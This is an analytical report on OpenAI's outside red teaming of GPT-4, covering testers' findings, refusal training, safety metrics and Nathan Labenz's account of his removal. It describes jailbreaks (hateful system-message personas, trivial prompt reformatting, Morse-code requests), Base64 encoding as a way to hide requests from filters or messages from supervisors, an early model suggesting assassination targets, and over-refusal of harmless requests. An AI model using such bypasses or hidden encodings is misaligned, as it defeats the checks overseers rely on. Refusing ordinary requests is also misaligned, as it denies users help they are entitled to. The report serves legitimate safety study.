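OpenAI hired outside security specialists to test GPT-4 on two different skills, finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Someone might find a flaw by noticing that a program accepts whatever a user types without checking it. An attacker then has to write code that uses the flaw to break in, and a small mistake can make that code useless.

The specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the program was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Many commercial programs were far too long. GPT-4 performed poorly at building exploits. OpenAI also found that it was no better than existing hacking tools at scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and worse at finding previously unknown flaws. It could speed up some routine work, such as reading through logs or summarising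 data from an attack.

OpenAI doesn't name the tools or describe the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Still, comparing GPT-4 with what attackers could already do is more informative than reporting only that it could explain a flaw, because it shows that an attacker with a good scanner had little reason to switch.

In the card's example, GPT-4-launch listed five weaknesses in a program, including insecure password storage, and suggested fixes. A defender would want the same list as an attacker. Refusing to produce it would make the model less useful to the many programmers checking their own work, while an attacker could still use other tools.

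The specialists also looked at social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access. GPT-4 was not a ready-made improvement on current methods because it struggled to list targets and to use recent information to make messages more convincing. But when a tester supplied background about the target, it wrote realistic deceptive messages, and one tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone sent them, so its judgement that the model was effective seems to rest on how the messages looked to testers who knew they were fake. Sending the emails to employees without warning would have provided stronger evidence, but it would also have been much harder to justify.

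### Propaganda and hateful content

OpenAI says its red-teaming results suggest that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The editor matters because the model made things up, and readers who catch a source inventing facts stop trusting it. Testers also got GPT-4 to produce plausible plans for turning members of a group against each other, and realistic messages tailored to a person whose details they had supplied.

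OpenAI uses the word "rival" but describes no test in which readers compared GPT-4's work with a human's. The measurements it cites come from earlier studies of GPT-3, in which people found the older model's arguments on divisive political subjects almost as persuasive as arguments written by humans. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to do better because it was better at related language tasks. That was a reasonable guess, but the testers don't seem to have measured whether anyone changed their mind.

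In another set of tests, the model produced text favourable to autocratic governments in several languages. It was especially good at picking up and following small hints about what the user wanted. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and says that more testing would be needed to establish whether the choice of language changed the answers. If a question gets a more pro-government answer in one language than in another, the cause could be the language or some hint that the translation introduced.

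Paul Röttger, the hate-speech researcher, worked on harmful content, including extremist recruitment, self-harm and graphic violence. OpenAI found that GPT-4-early would produce all of these when testers tried to get them. The card prints seven requests for harmful content with both versions' answers. GPT-4-early gave harmful answers to all seven, while GPT-4-launch refused six and wrote a hostile sentence about Jewish people in response to the other. OpenAI chose the seven examples, so they don't show how often either version gave harmful answers in general.

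Röttger told Smith that he and others discussed "awful but lawful" content the most. Legal but vicious text is much harder to classify than a recruitment advertisement for a terrorist group, and Röttger was uneasy that private companies decide where to draw the line with little outside oversight. Two reviewers who draw the line in different places will also reach different totals when they count harmful answers in the same transcripts.

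### Bias and language

Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". When he asked about a particular group, he would get a biased or very prejudiced answer. A count of slurs would not capture the tone he described. He was the only African tester, so no one else in the group from the continent could confirm or dispute his observation.

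Roya Pakzad asked questions in English and Farsi to look for gendered answers, racial preferences and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups, and they persisted in later versions. She also found that the model made up more in Farsi than in English. This is one of the more useful results of the exercise because the same person questioned the same model in both languages, so differences between testers can't explain the gap.

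Murgia doesn't say how often GPT-4 invented information in each language or how many answers Pakzad checked. The direction of the result is plausible, because OpenAI says most of GPT-4's training data was in English, and a model trained on less text in a language has fewer facts to draw on when writing in that language. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model performs worse for speakers of some languages. Pakzad saw benefits in such a tool for non-native English speakers, but she worried about its effect on linguistic diversity and the cultures behind languages.

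Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon examined how the model portrayed different genders and found biases that reflected social inequalities. He also tried to get it to persuade him to undergo conversion therapy, which proponents claim can change a person's sexual orientation. Sap, who is queer, posed as a religious person and as someone from the American South, but GPT-4 kept opposing the idea. He took this as evidence that OpenAI had made deliberate, politically charged choices about how the model should answer. His results are compatible with Pakzad's, because a company can train a model to oppose one well-known harm without removing the many smaller assumptions in its descriptions of men and women.

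OpenAI also found bias in responses that contained no insults. Some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Refusals could be unfair too, if the model declined to write something discriminatory about one group but agreed to write it about another.

These tests concentrated on how the model described people and paid less attention to its use in helping to decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. OpenAI says such uses need careful testing across different groups, and its rules prohibit some of them, including high-risk government decisions. An employer could ask GPT-4 to rank applications and get inoffensive answers that still favoured one group. A tester looking for stereotypes would probably not notice, because the bias would show only in a comparison of many similar applications.

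### Military and criminal uses

Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations studies how AI might make accidental conflict between countries more or less likely. She told Gaulkin that she tested GPT-4 for about 10 hours, mostly on a version without the safety training. She looked at disinformation, hacking and data poisoning, or corrupting the data a system relies on, in this case to disrupt military security and weapons. She judged the model by whether it was much more dangerous than a tool like Google.

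She decided it wasn't. She found the detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel", but said of the model, "I didn't think it was that scary". She thought most of the risk came from malicious people who would exist anyway, and that GPT-4 was one more tool for them. She did not expect it, by itself, to let many people get around export controls or reach privileged knowledge.

Two weeks after that interview appeared, Murgia quoted Kahn on the same testing. Kahn said that when she looked into using the model to attack military computers, she had not expected "such a detailed how-to" that she could then refine. She sounds more worried here than in the interview, but the two accounts don't contradict each other, because instructions can be surprisingly detailed and still add little to what a capable attacker already knows. Still, each article alone gives a different impression of her findings,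 which is a reason for caution about testers who appear in only one.

Heather Frase of Georgetown University tested GPT-4 for criminal uses. Murgia reports her conclusions but not her results. Frase said the risks would keep growing as more people used the technology, because systems behave differently in real use. She based this prediction on her experience of testing systems in operation, and a few dozen people working with an unreleased model could not have confirmed it.

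OpenAI reports in its own summary that before the safeguards, GPT-4-early gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities and posed increased risks of helping people find websites that sold illegal goods and plan attacks. The company also found that someone could try to identify private individuals by combining GPT-4 with outside data. For example, the model could link a university email address to a phone number with an area code from the same state, and explain how it made the connection. Each step is harmless by itself, and a stalker could do the same by hand, but the model would make it quicker. OpenAI doesn't say which tester, if any, found this.

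### Subjects with little or nothing published

OpenAI also recruited outside forecasters with good records in prediction competitions to assess how different ways of releasing GPT-4 might affect a race between AI companies. OpenAI was concerned that such a race would lower safety standards. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce this danger. OpenAI gives no figures for the reduction, and calls its approach to such forecasts experimental.

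OpenAI had listed economics among the testers' fields, but the card's discussion of it relies mainly on published research and conversations with business partners. The card has no separate section on law, education or healthcare, which were also listed. Neither OpenAI nor Murgia reports what Anna Mills, the writing teacher, found about students' learning.

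## What OpenAI did with the findings and how testers judged it

A tester's report could change GPT-4 only if OpenAI agreed that the model's answer was wrong. Ahmad and colleagues call sorting these reports a key challenge after a red teaming campaign ends. Staff check whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

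Few people would dispute that instructions for making a poison are harmful, but it is harder to judge the "awful but lawful" text that Röttger discussed or a list of weak points in a program. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may have different expectations of a safe model. The company makes the final decision, so a tester could report an answer as harmful and later find that the released model still gives it. Their paper dates from 2024, and OpenAI may have handled the earlier reports from GPT-4 testers less formally.

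### Teaching GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI's clearest published example comes from chemistry. An expert got an early version of GPT-4 to write out the synthesis of a dangerous chemical. OpenAI collected extra training data on such requests, and the version of 14 March 2023 refused the same prompt.

Training on that one prompt would have achieved little, because the next person would word the request differently. The model had to be trained on many such requests, with some signal of which answers were good. Much of that signal came from RLHF. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI told them to favour refusals for certain kinds of request.

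Where those instructions were vague, the model learned unwanted behaviors. OpenAI found that it was still brittle after this training and sometimes too cautious. When someone asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused because smoking is harmful. A later version said it couldn't endorse smoking but suggested discount and duty-free shops.

OpenAI dealt with these gaps by adding a grader, which it calls a rule-based reward model. The grader is GPT-4 itself, following written instructions. During training, it reads the model's answer to a prompt and picks the option that fits from a multiple-choice rubric written by people. OpenAI's simplest example has four options: a refusal in the style the company wants, a refusal in a style it doesn't want (such as an evasive one), forbidden content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The model earns a reward for refusing a harmful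 request or answering a harmless one. Another rubric in the card has 18 options and separates a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons.

OpenAI combined the grader's reward with the one based on human rankings, and the two can disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward based on rankings is 0.8 for a full answer to a harmful request and 0.3 for a refusal. The grader's reward must then be more than 0.5 higher for the refusal, or training will push the model towards answering. OpenAI calculated how much weight the grader's reward needed to override such unwanted preferences. It also rewrote some of the ranking data that conflicted with the rubrics.

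This training drew partly on the testers' prompts. According to OpenAI, the main set of prompts came from people using its products, with their consent. Software and human reviewers sorted these prompts into categories, and OpenAI then added others from red teamers, its own models and other datasets. It doesn't give the proportions, but 50 people working 10 to 40 hours each could hardly have written more than a small fraction of the prompts that a popular product collects.

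The testers' prompts may still have mattered more than their number suggests. Until GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI's own public products ran on weaker models, so users probably wrote most of their prompts for those models. People don't often ask for things they have seen a program fail at. The testers knew what GPT-4 could do and wrote their requests with that in mind.

OpenAI also had to stop the model from refusing too much. A model trained only on malicious questions about poisons may learn to refuse a parent who asks which cleaning products are toxic. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite forbidden requests into similar but allowed ones, and used the graders to make sure that GPT-4 answered them. A single tester's prompt could thus help train GPT-4 both to refuse a forbidden request and to answer allowed requests that resembled it.

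Labellers also tried to talk the model out of its refusals, and OpenAI trained on the results. The training made GPT-4 more robust but didn't eliminate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

### Findings that became tests

OpenAI turned some findings into evaluations, which it could rerun quickly and cheaply on later versions. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters. In Base64, the word "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Red teaming showed that GPT-4 could convert text into such codes and back. OpenAI then invested in evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

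Base64 is an encoding that anyone can reverse with free software. Ahmad and colleagues don't explain why the ability worried OpenAI, but there are two likely reasons. A user could hide a forbidden request from a filter that looks for English words, and two models could exchange messages that a human supervisor couldn't read at a glance. The example shows why open-ended testing is useful, since a company is unlikely to write a test for an ability it hasn't noticed. However, the paper gives no scores from these evaluations, so it is unclear how well GPT-4 did or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

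A similar weakness turned up after the release. Shane Jones, the engineer whom OpenAI thanks in the card, found that GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI describes this as an inconsistency that it is still researching. The model could evidently read Morse code well enough to follow the requests, but its refusal training, which was mostly in English, didn't carry over.

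Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps more fully for DALL-E 3. Testers found gaps in its defences against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. For some of these subjects, staff gave GPT-4 the testers' prompts and had it write many more like them. A language model rewrites each user's request before DALL-E 3 makes the picture. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether this model had either refused each bad request or changed it enough.

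Starting from human prompts makes sense because automated attackers often repeat attacks that already work or invent new ones that don't, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports. The company found that more capable models help with this problem by generating goals for an attack and judging whether it succeeded.

### Findings that refusals could not fix

Refusal training suits problems that start with a harmful request, but Pakzad and Gollo had found stereotypes and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI concedes that a model can refuse harmful requests and still stereotype people when it answers harmless ones. It also says that neither refusals nor filtering the training data can effectively fix a model that works worse for some groups than for others.

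To reduce invented facts, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train the model that scores answers. It also had GPT-4 list the invented facts in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them, repeating this until it found none, up to five times. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at sticking to a text it had been given. OpenAI doesn't report either result for Farsi, so the gap Pakzad found between the two languages could have remained despite the improvement.

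Two examples in the card show GPT-4-launch handling bias awkwardly. When asked for a program to score people's attractiveness by race and gender, GPT-4-early wrote one. GPT-4-launch also complied but added warnings, which OpenAI says may not discourage unsafe use. In the other example, a user asked for jokes for a friendly roast of a Muslim man in a wheelchair. GPT-4-launch declined, and OpenAI remarks that assuming offence can itself be offensive.

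Outside the model, OpenAI trained new classifiers to spot misuse, and warned, suspended or banned people who repeatedly broke its rules. After the security tests, it taught GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. In its account of the chemistry test with outside tools, OpenAI names no specific remedy but recommends that developers test powerful models together with the systems around them. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't address White's complaint that the safeguards had no effect once the model was calling tools.

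### What the safety figures measure

OpenAI reports that after safety training, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when people asked about sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a public collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

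The first two figures are changes, so they don't show how often GPT-4 still responded improperly. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40 out of 100 disallowed requests, for example, an 82% reduction would leave about seven. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart, but doesn't say alongside it how many prompts it used, and describes them only as a challenging set meant to draw out unsafe or sensitive answers. The chart includes two versions of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI doesn't say which one it used for the 82%.

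These figures appear in the same document as the experts' findings, but they can't show how much the GPT-4 cohort contributed. GPT-3.5 is an older model that differs from GPT-4 in ability and safety training, and most of the training prompts came from users. OpenAI attributes the improvement to all its methods combined. To isolate the testers' share, it would have had to train a second copy of GPT-4 without their prompts and findings, then give both copies the same test. Publishing GPT-4-early's score would have been much easier and would at least have shown the safeguards' combined effect, but the chart omits that version.

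OpenAI also built the tests, ran them and reported the results. It focused them on the subjects it considered most dangerous and those it was already working on. That was a reasonable way to check whether the training had worked, but it revealed little about subjects that neither the training nor the tests covered. OpenAI used classifiers both to train the model and to help judge its answers. If the classifiers used for training and testing missed the same harmful answers, GPT-4 could have learned to produce text that they would rate as safe but an expert would not.

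The better evidence of the testers' influence comes from individual cases, such as the chemistry request, the Base64 evaluations and the prompts that Röttger retried after OpenAI made changes. Murgia goes further, writing that the alarming findings allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI itself says only that it reduced the risk in many areas and that many risks remain.

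OpenAI also published examples of attacks that still worked at launch. One of the most effective used the system message, which developers use to give the model background instructions on how to behave. By giving the model a hateful character to play, an attacker could get text that it would otherwise refuse to write. OpenAI explains that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but not its underlying abilities. GPT-4 therefore still had the knowledge that worried the weapons and chemistry testers, even after it was trained to withhold it.

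### The forecasters' advice

The outside forecasters predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would each ease the race between AI companies. Acting on this would have required OpenAI to change the launch, whereas it could address some other findings by adding prompts to a dataset.

OpenAI asked the forecasters how changing GPT-4's timing, publicity and sales approach would affect concrete signs of a race, but it doesn't say what the signs were. It reports no prediction about sales. The forecasters made more recommendations than the two OpenAI published, since it introduces those two as examples of "several things" that would help.

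OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, without waiting the further six months (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, Fortune). OpenAI says it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it was worried about a race, and that some of the safety work had started earlier. It doesn't give the date of the forecasts or the launch date the forecasters had in mind. If they meant six months on top of the time already spent, which is the natural reading, GPT-4 would have come out around September 2023.

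The launch wasn't especially quiet either. The forecasters had compared possible publicity with the release of GPT-3. The day after GPT-4 came out, Fortune ran an article by Jeremy Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. OpenAI announced at the start of its technical report that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10%. The company withheld the model's size and training methods, which may have made GPT-4 harder to copy, but a competitor doesn't need those details to decide that it has to catch up.

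OpenAI gives a partial reply on publicity. It says it had learned from recent launches, probably including ChatGPT's, that keeping quiet has limited effect when a product is easy to use and lets people do something new. This is a fair objection to relying on quiet publicity, because users will spread the news themselves, but it doesn't explain why a quieter launch would have done harm. OpenAI offers no reply on the delay.

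The arguments against waiting were that a rival might have released a similar model first and that OpenAI believed it learned about risks by watching real use. Outsiders can't tell whether these reasons should have outweighed the benefit of waiting, because they don't know how large that benefit was predicted to be. OpenAI may also have considered the advice carefully and rejected it. The public evidence shows only that OpenAI asked for expert advice on the danger of a race, published two of the recommendations, and followed neither in full.

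In a related study, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. It also identified many conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the exchange of unwritten know-how between scientists. In the technical report, OpenAI credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the work on acceleration forecasting, but it doesn't name the outside forecasters.

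### What the testers thought of OpenAI's work

Many of the testers thought OpenAI had assessed the model's safety rigorously before the launch, according to Murgia. Maarten Sap said the company had "done a pretty darn good job at getting rid of overt toxicity", though he had found less obvious biases in how GPT-4 portrayed men and women.

The testers who looked at national security disagreed about how safe GPT-4 was, but Lauren Kahn and others who tested its security risks found that its answers became considerably safer over the months they spent on it. Their judgment is useful because the same people compared the versions, and they were harder to fool than an automatic test. It also matches OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests about computer security. However, Murgia gives no counts, and a tester who retries an old prompt on a new version may learn only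 that OpenAI has fixed the answer to that prompt.

One technology ethics group was less impressed than the testers. Within a month of the release, it complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, that GPT-4 was "biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety". Both could have been right, because the testers were mostly comparing GPT-4 with its own earlier versions, while the group was asking whether the product was fit for the public.

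When Murgia asked about the prejudice Gollo had encountered in GPT-4's answers, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still show bias. OpenAI had written in March that correcting the biases would take time and that it wanted public input on how far users should be able to customise the model's behaviour.

### Stronger tests before internet access

The most common worry among the testers who spoke to Murgia was about connecting language models to outside sources, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT plug-ins, which it launched after GPT-4. Plug-ins let the chatbot use the services of companies such as Expedia and Instacart to book a trip or order groceries for someone.

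José Hernández-Orallo, the professor from Valencia, said GPT-4 was frozen, meaning it learned nothing new after its training and had no memory of earlier conversations. Connecting it to the internet would partly remove that limit, he said, and could make it very powerful. Dan Hendrycks feared a world in which people were "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could access someone's bank account, publish their private information or send the police to their house. He wanted much more robust safety evaluations before anyone let AI systems do such things.

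Their argument depends on the difference between a harmful answer and a harmful action. A person can ignore bad advice but can't stop a payment the model has already made. White's results with chemistry tools support the concern.

OpenAI replied that it took safety seriously, had tested the plug-ins before launching them, and would update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it. Hendrycks was asking for tests strong enough to justify the access, but the reply addressed only whether there had been tests. Murgia doesn't report what OpenAI's tests involved or what result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI's own system card recommends a precautionary principle under which, once dangerous abilities pass a critical threshold, developers should require assurance of sufficient safety, but it doesn't define the threshold.

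### A public register and risk labels

Several testers warned OpenAI not to stop testing once GPT-4 was on sale. Röttger told Smith that it was "very difficult to predict how these models will be used". Heather Frase wanted a public ledger where people could report incidents caused by language models. She compared it to existing systems for reporting cyberattacks and consumer fraud.

A register of this kind would reveal problems that a group of experts can't find. One person who receives a convincing fraudulent message will probably blame the sender, and only a collection of similar reports would show that many criminals were using the same model. The register would also let people outside the company see the pattern. Attribution would be difficult, because the victim of a fraud rarely knows whether a program wrote the message, let alone which one.

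OpenAI did part of what Frase proposed, but privately. OpenAI says it investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse, and that its reviewers studied how people used its systems. Only OpenAI could see those records, and they covered what users did with the model, but not always what happened to other people afterwards. Murgia reports no reply to Frase's proposal.

Sara Kingsley, the labour economist from Carnegie Mellon, wanted companies to advertise a model's harms and risks clearly, "like a nutrition label". She thought people needed to know what the frequent problems were, and that the work would never be finished. A system card does some of this, and OpenAI says it took the idea from earlier proposals for documenting AI models. But a food label is useful because it is short and every manufacturer has to report the same quantities. OpenAI's card is a long technical document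 with hand-picked examples, so nobody could use it to compare how often GPT-4 and a competing product invent medical facts, for example.

OpenAI asked companies building on its models to give users detailed documentation of what the systems could and couldn't do. This left much of the documentation to those companies, which knew less about GPT-4 than OpenAI did.

### Violet teaming

Aviv Ovadya, the Harvard researcher, thought even very thorough red teaming would not address a large part of the problem. He told Marketplace that GPT-4 could also damage things OpenAI doesn't own, such as public institutions and people's trust in what they read. In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", in which developers would also help defend public institutions, if possible with the same technology.

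If a model writes persuasive fraudulent emails, a red team would report them, and the developer would train the model to refuse to write them. A violet team would also use the model to build a tool that recognises such emails and warns recipients. The tool would still help if someone got around the refusals or switched to another company's model. Ovadya argued that for this to work, the people building protective tools needed access to the technology before everyone else, and as much time as possible to use it.

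OpenAI had given GPT-4 to at least one business customer seven months before the release, so early access for defenders would have been practical. But a violet teaming tool that detects fraud or manipulation will make mistakes, and an attacker can test messages against it until one gets through. Violet teaming also costs money, which a developer may have little reason to spend on protecting other people. Ovadya noted that many people were calling for slower development but that "the economic incentives aren't there", so he emphasized making society more resilient quickly.

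He was also dissatisfied with the choice between giving everyone access to such technology and trusting companies to be responsible. Instead, he wanted a representative sample of the people AI would affect to help decide the limits. In the citizen assemblies he has proposed, organisers pay randomly chosen members of the public to learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations to technology companies. According to Marketplace, the European Union has used a similar process, and Meta ran small pilots in five countries on what Facebook should do about climate misinformation. A plan to try it at Twitter had support until the company laid off almost everyone involved.

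Marketplace includes no response from OpenAI. In the system card, OpenAI encouraged research into ways for the public to help decide how models should behave, and into helping people understand AI. It also promised recommendations on how society could prepare for AI's effects. These plans overlap with Ovadya's, but they don't commit OpenAI to giving defenders a head start or accepting an assembly's decision. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that more work was still needed to gather and use the public's views.

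### Research by former testers

Early access may also have helped the testers' careers, an advantage that Ahmad and colleagues think could be unfair to other researchers and businesses. The clearest example may be Andrew White, who connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools months before OpenAI released it. By the time he discussed his testing with Labenz on a podcast, he was head of science at Future House and working on automating scientific discovery.

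Ahmad and colleagues' paper cites later research by several other members of the GPT-4 cohort. Mantas Mazeika, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks helped create *HarmBench* (2024), a standard framework for comparing automated attacks on language models and how well the models refuse them. Mazeika and Hendrycks also contributed to *DecodingTrust*, which assesses the trustworthiness of GPT models, and Sap contributed to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Jake Hecla and Andrew Lohn worked with OpenAI's Sarah Shoker and others on a 2023 workshop report about confidence-building measures for AI.

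These projects are close to the testers' work for OpenAI, but the testers had mostly been working in the same fields before OpenAI hired them. Other researchers could use GPT-4 by the time *HarmBench* and *WildTeaming at Scale* appeared. Early access may have given the testers ideas and contacts, but their publications can't show whether they would have done the same research without it.

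## Nathan Labenz's account of taking his concerns to the board

Nathan Labenz, a video software entrepreneur who had volunteered for the red team, says he took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2022, while GPT-4 was still secret. He says OpenAI then removed him from the project. The testers who criticised OpenAI in the press did so after it had released the model.

Almost everything known about the episode comes from Nathan Labenz himself. He published his essay in November 2023, about a year after the events, and released a spoken version on his podcast on 22 November. In December, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replayed about an hour of that recording along with its 27 November interview with him.

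A crisis at OpenAI prompted Labenz to tell his story. On 17 November, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Labenz thought his story might help explain what the directors had meant. He did not name anyone else involved, including the director he had spoken to.

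### From customer to tester

Labenz's company, Waymark, had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a March 2023 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says Waymark joined a program in early 2022 that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and came with an account manager and technical help. He soon gave OpenAI feedback more often than he asked it for help, and Waymark got an early preview of GPT-4. He had also just stepped down as chief executive to work on AI full time.

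OpenAI interviewed Labenz as a customer soon after he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022. When staff asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, he replied that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. They said earlier models had seemed important inside the company but then failed to catch on. Labenz took this as a sign that they did not understand what they had built, though it was a sensible reason for caution. When he asked about a safety review, they invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

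Labenz says he worked unpaid, 80-hour weeks for two months. Those months seem to start with the customer preview in late August, so some of his roughly 700 hours came before he joined the red team. He says that for a while he wrote about half of all the posts in the channel.

### What he tested

Labenz asked how capable GPT-4 was and, separately, how well OpenAI could control it. To test its capability, he gave it problems he had already discussed with professionals. Years earlier, a dentist with an unusual theory had left a lump of white material on the back of one of Labenz's teeth, and a second dentist had since told him how to remove it. He described the lump to GPT-4 without giving the second dentist's answer. GPT-4's reply expressed doubt that leaving it there was standard practice, suggested what the material might be, and recommended almost the same treatment as the second dentist.

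This was a clever way for someone without medical training to check medical advice, because he already knew what a professional had said. However, it worked only for his own past problems, most of which were routine, and it depended on his memory of the original conversation.

OpenAI told the testers not to run benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. Labenz technically complied by typing in individual questions by hand. At least twice, he read a new paper reporting that language models could not do some task, tried a few of its questions on GPT-4, and found that the model did about as well as people. He concluded that GPT-4 matched experts on many routine tasks but did not make new discoveries. For example, it could write code to order a chemical synthesis from a remote laboratory but could not find a new cancer drug.

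In a more ambitious experiment, Labenz built a system in which GPT-4 answered questions by writing and running code in several nested steps, then checked its own answer. He asked it who the reigning monarch was, which had changed that September when Queen Elizabeth II died. The code searched a web page's headline for one phrase and didn't find it, so the system answered that she was still queen. GPT-4 then approved the answer because the code looked reasonable. Warning GPT-4 about its overconfidence helped only a little.

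This failure helped persuade him that GPT-4 was not capable enough to escape human control, but it did not rule out misuse by people. The early version refused none of his requests, including those for help planning mass attacks. When he posed as someone desperate to slow down AI, the model suggested assassination unprompted, then named people in the field and gave reasons for choosing each one.

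Labenz later asked two older OpenAI systems a similar violent question. They also answered it, but too superficially to help anyone. He considered answering such questions an old problem that GPT-4's greater knowledge had made more serious. OpenAI's system card, which includes harmful answers from GPT-4-early, supports his description of the early version.

### The safety version

Labenz saw three or four versions of the model. He cared most about the "-safety" version, which OpenAI expected to refuse requests in every unsafe category. In his essay, he writes that it failed the most basic test, a plain question about how to kill as many people as possible. On the podcast, he says it refused the plain question but answered after he made a trivial change to the prompt's format.

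The podcast version is more detailed and slightly more favorable to OpenAI, since it means the refusal training had some effect. The safeguard was still very weak in either version, and Labenz says everything he tried beyond the plain question got past it, usually within minutes.

When he reported this, OpenAI's staff asked whether he was definitely using the new version and said they could not reproduce the result. He says he replied with many screenshots. Staff who tried only the plain question would have seen a refusal, which could explain the disagreement, but Labenz does not say what they tried.

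The exchange damaged Labenz's confidence in the project, which he already thought was weak. One tester had reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, and Labenz was sure the tester had prompted it badly. He posted better prompts in reply to such reports, but OpenAI's team rarely did the same. He also thought the staff were treating the work as one task among many, while he had given up everything else to do it.

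### Questions OpenAI would not answer

Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and what it would do if it could not control a later, more powerful model. The staff told him they would not release GPT-4 in its current form and had a plan for its successors, but they would not describe the plan. He says he told them he did not want to know the model's training methods or size, only whether there was a reasonable plan. They answered that this was outside the scope of the programme.

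Labenz still supported the release. He told OpenAI that the good would greatly outweigh the bad and that GPT-4, even without safeguards, was not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He was more concerned about later models. OpenAI was producing a new model about every 18 months, he reasoned, and each was much more capable than the last, but he had seen no comparable improvement in its control of them. If that continued, he thought the next model might be too dangerous to release.

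The argument was weak in its evidence about control. Labenz had seen one unfinished attempt at a safety version, over two months, and couldn't tell how quickly OpenAI was improving it. He later called what he had seen "a slice in time". But he had asked OpenAI for the information that would have corrected him, and it had declined. His reassurance about GPT-4 itself also came early. Labenz had already left when White, the chemist, gave the model outside tools in late November or December and changed his mind about the danger.

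### The director and the removal

Labenz told the team that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt obliged to tell someone above them. As he remembers it, they replied, "You got to do what you got to do." They didn't forbid it, but they didn't suggest anyone he could speak to either.

He then consulted a few friends who knew AI safety well. He described what GPT-4 could do, which they had heard about only in rumours, and they shared his concern that OpenAI's control of its models was falling behind. They advised him not to go public. They said the board included serious people whom OpenAI had chosen because they cared about the long-term safety of AI. He then met a board member through one of the friends' contacts.

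The director Labenz spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had not used it. Labenz, who had by then been using it for more than two months as a customer, had expected the director to know the model about as well as he did. He remembers the director being confident of getting access on request. He urged the director to try GPT-4 and to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up with its models. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

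Soon afterwards, the people running the red team project called him by video and told him that they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI and that they were ending his participation. Labenz objected that he had acted responsibly, since he had consulted a few trusted people and avoided the media. He later learned that another red teamer he had consulted had warned OpenAI that Labenz was thinking of taking the matter further. He believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them.

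The director sent Labenz a closing note saying that the team had reported him "guilty of indiscretions" and that the director would now pursue the matter internally. Labenz says the director also gave him some assurance of continuing to press for safety. Labenz does not know what the director did next, so his complaint may have had effects he never saw.

Labenz's account leaves it unclear which conversation led the team to remove him. The team's stated reason, that he had talked to outsiders, plainly applies to his friends but less clearly to the director, since directors are responsible for overseeing the company. The other tester's warning was about his plan to escalate, and the team may not have distinguished between the two conversations.

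Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress. He decided to wait, partly because he could tell the story later and partly because he had neglected the rest of his life for two months.

### The story he told in March 2023

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, Labenz had talked about his testing for more than an hour on The Cognitive Revolution. He described the assassination answer, his frustration with the staff's silence and his reports to the project team and "some broader leadership at OpenAI". But he said then that "the program wound down", whereas in November he said OpenAI had removed him.

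In November 2023 he acknowledged that he had never told the last chapter of the story. He explained that telling it earlier would have seemed like an attack on OpenAI, and that Waymark was proud of being featured on OpenAI's website. These reasons are believable and suggest that his earlier public statements were milder than his private views. He also hosted a podcast about AI and released the fuller version in a week when many people wanted inside information about OpenAI. That gave him some reason to make the story sound important, though he repeatedly played down his own part in it.

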